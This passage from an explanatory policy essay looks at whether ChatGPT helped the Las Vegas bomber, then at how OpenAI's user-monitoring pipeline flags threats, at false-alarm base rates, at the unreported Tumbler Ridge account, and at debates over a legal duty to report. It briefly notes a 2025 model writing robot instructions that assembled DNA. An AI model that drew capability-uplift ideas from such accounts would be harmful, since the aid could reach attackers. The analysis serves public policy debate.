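Neither result applies directly to Las Vegas. The computer study seems closer to Livelsberger's use of ChatGPT to find information, but its problems were far harder than asking about a shop or a state law. AI can add little when an internet user can already find the answer. The laboratory trial measured whether people could perform physical tasks, but Hong and colleagues left out buying materials, the subject of many of Livelsberger's queries. Their participants also needed manual skills that take weeks to acquire, whereas Livelsberger loaded a truck with retail goods. He was a trained soldier using ordinary ChatGPT, while they were novices using chatbots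 without safety filters.

The trials make it seem less likely that ChatGPT helped him much, because their biggest gains came on problems that are hard to solve using the internet, and most of his could be solved that way without much difficulty. In a closer test, researchers would ask people with and without a chatbot to answer his actual queries, time them, and have an explosives expert mark the answers. This would cost less than eight weeks of laboratory work, but the researchers would have to keep the answers private.

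A firm finding that ChatGPT made no difference to Livelsberger would not show how much the models of 2026 could contribute to an attack. He used a version from December 2024, and his published queries are mostly short factual questions. Chan and colleagues describe newer systems that plan a series of steps and operate other software. In one set of experiments, an OpenAI model released in 2025 wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA with the intended sequences. Doing part of the technical work is much closer to the active engineering help that Mowshowitz had in mind than answering Livelsberger's published queries was.

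## Whether the chats could have been noticed and reported

Livelsberger's chats could have revealed his plan even if ChatGPT told him nothing he could not have found with a search engine. OpenAI held his queries for five days before the explosion. Whether anyone could have noticed them in that time and told the police is a separate question from whether ChatGPT made the attack easier to carry out.

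### Two views of the queries

At the briefing on 7 January 2025, Sheriff McMahill was asked whether an agency could have flagged the queries. KTNV reported that he did not believe that capability existed. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported more broadly that he doubted the chats could have raised any flags before the explosion.

It is mostly true that police could not have noticed the chats, because US police cannot routinely read people's private chats. But it is doubtful that nobody could have noticed them, because OpenAI had the text and could run software over it. The company's published policies already said "we proactively monitor for new abuse trends", although watching for trends is different from looking for one dangerous person.

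Zvi Mowshowitz took the opposite view, writing in *AI #99* that it was "pretty obvious" from the queries that Livelsberger was planning to build a bomb, and that an automated check could have recognised this "without many false positives". To protect privacy, the check would return only a yes or no, and nobody would see the chat itself. But a "yes" is not much use until someone reads the chat, so this design mainly protects users whose chats are not flagged.

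Mowshowitz was also judging with hindsight, since he knew about the explosion and was reading queries that police had chosen to display. He added that many suspects' Google searches look just as revealing after their arrest, but that comparison leaves out everyone who typed similar things and did nothing. Livelsberger's questions about exploding targets, guns and phones that need no personal details are more suspicious together than any single query, and software could plausibly have flagged the combination. Nobody has published a test of how many hobby shooters it would also have flagged.

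### How OpenAI's monitoring works

OpenAI looked for Livelsberger's chats only after police had named him. A February 2026 New York Times article, reprinted in The Star, mentions no earlier alert.

Later in 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI set up AutoInvestigator, a channel on its internal messaging platform where staff can see worrying activity by users. An automated system assesses the activity and creates an alert when a user's behavior seems to be getting more frightening, according to a member of the investigations team who spoke anonymously.

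OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post of 28 April, describes the process around AutoInvestigator without naming it. Software scans what users write and how they behave. Its tools include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash matching, which compares files with a list of known ones. Trained staff then read the flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for a deeper investigation or ban the user. OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The post gives no figures for how often the software misses a threat or raises a false alarm.

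This system might well have flagged Livelsberger. OpenAI says it now looks for patterns across long conversations because a single message can seem harmless on its own, and most of his messages did. The company would have been less likely to call the police, because in the published queries he named no target or date and expressed no wish to hurt anyone.

A call to police might not have stopped him either. McMahill said Livelsberger had no criminal history and neither the FBI nor Las Vegas police had been aware of him. Officers would have found a serving soldier asking about goods that shops sell openly. A visit from them might have changed his mind, but the published queries alone would have given them little reason to arrest him.

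### False alarms

Monitoring on this scale also produces many false alarms, because very few users are planning an attack. A worked example shows the effect, though all its numbers are assumptions except the 800 million weekly users.

Suppose that one user in a million, or 800 people, is planning an attack in a given week, and that an automated check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag 720 people who are planning attacks and about 800,000 who are not, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

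Suppose that human reviewers keep 90% of the real cases and dismiss 99% of the false ones. They would be left with 648 real cases and about 8,000 false ones. If they reported all of these cases, then every week police would hear about roughly twelve harmless people for each attacker.

If one user in a million is an attacker, a check would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless user in a million for half of its flags to be correct. A check that wrongly flags one in a thousand might meet Mowshowitz's description, but nearly all of its flags would be wrong. The real error rates could be better or worse than these. If attackers are rarer than one user in a million, which is quite possible, the proportion of false alarms would be higher.

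Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team who previously worked at Google, told The New York Times that threats are in some ways easier to judge in a chat than in a search. He called a Google search for "how to bomb" "extremely cryptic", whereas a conversation contains much more information. He also listed people whose chats look like threats but aren't, including fiction writers, people indulging a fantasy, and researchers who invent credible threats to see how chatbots handle them.

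### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian whose chats discussed gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and considered telling the police. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes the standard they applied, an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". They decided the chats did not meet it, banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

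On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people, including children at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the authorities after the attack.

This case is much stronger evidence about monitoring than Livelsberger's. The software flagged the future killer about eight months before the shooting, and a person read her chats. If there was a failure, it was the decision not to report her. It is still uncertain whether a report would have prevented the shooting, because that depends on what the police already knew about her and what they could lawfully have done.

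O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She said OpenAI would report the account under the new criteria if it found it today, but she wrote this knowing that the user had killed people. The ban had not warned anyone, and it did not reliably keep Van Rootselaar off the service. The letter disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, although it has a system for catching banned users who return.

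By O'Leary's account, OpenAI began revising the criteria several months before her letter, and so probably before the shooting. If so, it either didn't recheck the accounts it had already banned or didn't recheck this one. Solomon asked for such a recheck in March. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that he wanted the company to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year. He later said that OpenAI would apply its new standards to past cases, but the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

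### Referrals since the shooting

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is about 15 a week, far fewer than in the worked example, so the company is evidently reporting very few of the people who use ChatGPT. The figure is hard to interpret further because, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, OpenAI did not give a figure for any earlier quarter or say how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

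The company said that the referrals were disrupting violent plots, and linked to a news report about a farmer in Brazil. Investigators accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man was released with an electronic bracelet on 13 August after 54 days in custody. He must therefore have been arrested in June, so the referral was not one of the 200.

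His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his queries, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, a court would be judging his intentions from one side of the conversation. The public has also seen only one side of Livelsberger's chats.

OpenAI announced new restrictions on the same day. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and give teenagers less practical information about weapons. These rules would probably not have affected Livelsberger, since he was an adult and his published queries did not dwell on violence. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates.

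### The dispute over a duty to report

US law limits what OpenAI can tell the police. Privacy laws from the early days of email generally bar technology companies from disclosing the contents of users' conversations unless a judge authorises it. The laws make exceptions for child-exploitation images and for emergencies that threaten death or serious physical injury. The emergency exception permits disclosure but does not require it. It helps explain why OpenAI's standard refers to imminent risk, since a vague worry about a user is not an emergency.

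Police can ask for data under the emergency exception too, but they have seldom done so. OpenAI received ten emergency requests from governments in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 requests for the first half of 2026. Police can only ask about someone they already suspect, so an emergency request would not have helped with Livelsberger.

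Marple thinks the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible. He wants lawmakers to make chatbot companies file suspicious-activity reports, as banks must when a transaction may be linked to a crime. He argues that companies have a reason not to report, because a report can expose what their product contributed to a plan. OpenAI told The New York Times that it is cautious because police questioning can be very distressing for someone who turns out to have meant no harm.

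Sean Zadig, the chief information security officer at Yahoo, believes companies have an ethical obligation to act on threats they find. But he opposes a legal duty, which he said "would make things potentially worse." The US Constitution restricts searches by the government, but normally not a private company's searches of its own users' messages. If the law made companies do this work for the police, Zadig said, they might become agents of the government, and their investigations could become unconstitutional searches.

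His objection is strongest against a law that orders companies to search. Lawmakers could instead require them to report only what their own monitoring has found. That would reduce the constitutional problem, though perhaps not remove it, and it would give companies a reason to monitor less.

Mike German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns on civil liberties, warned that more reports could overwhelm the police, who can do little with information that is not "timely, relevant and actionable". Companies already have to report child-exploitation material, and OpenAI filed 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Those reports are an imperfect guide to how reporting threats would work, because software can match many illegal images against known files, while recognising a threat usually takes judgement.

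The worked example supports German's argument if companies have to report every automated flag. It is weaker evidence against a duty to report only when trained reviewers see a serious danger. That duty might have covered Van Rootselaar, since OpenAI's staff had considered reporting her. It probably would not have covered Livelsberger unless the reviewers inferred a good deal from his queries.

### Canada and the US states

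Canada's government has so far proposed disclosure rules. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which had its first reading on 10 June, would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and chatbots. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*, companies would have to describe any procedure they have for alerting police to a risk of death or serious injury, and disclose how often they use it. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* explains that the commission could also issue guidance on when to contact police.

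The bill would separately require chatbot services to refer users to crisis services if they express an intention to harm themselves or others. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that the bill does not define which services are appropriate, and that they could include the federal police. The government acknowledged in October, while Parliament was still considering the bill, that it engages the Canadian right against unreasonable search and seizure.

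Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, prefers greater transparency over police reporting. British Columbia wanted more than the federal bill offers (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company chose not to tell police about Van Rootselaar. According to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026), no court has yet tested the claims or held an AI company to such a duty to warn.

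Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning. Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that it had received a subpoena from several states about user safety, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). The company said it had cooperated with police and that ChatGPT had repeatedly encouraged the people in the Florida cases to seek help.
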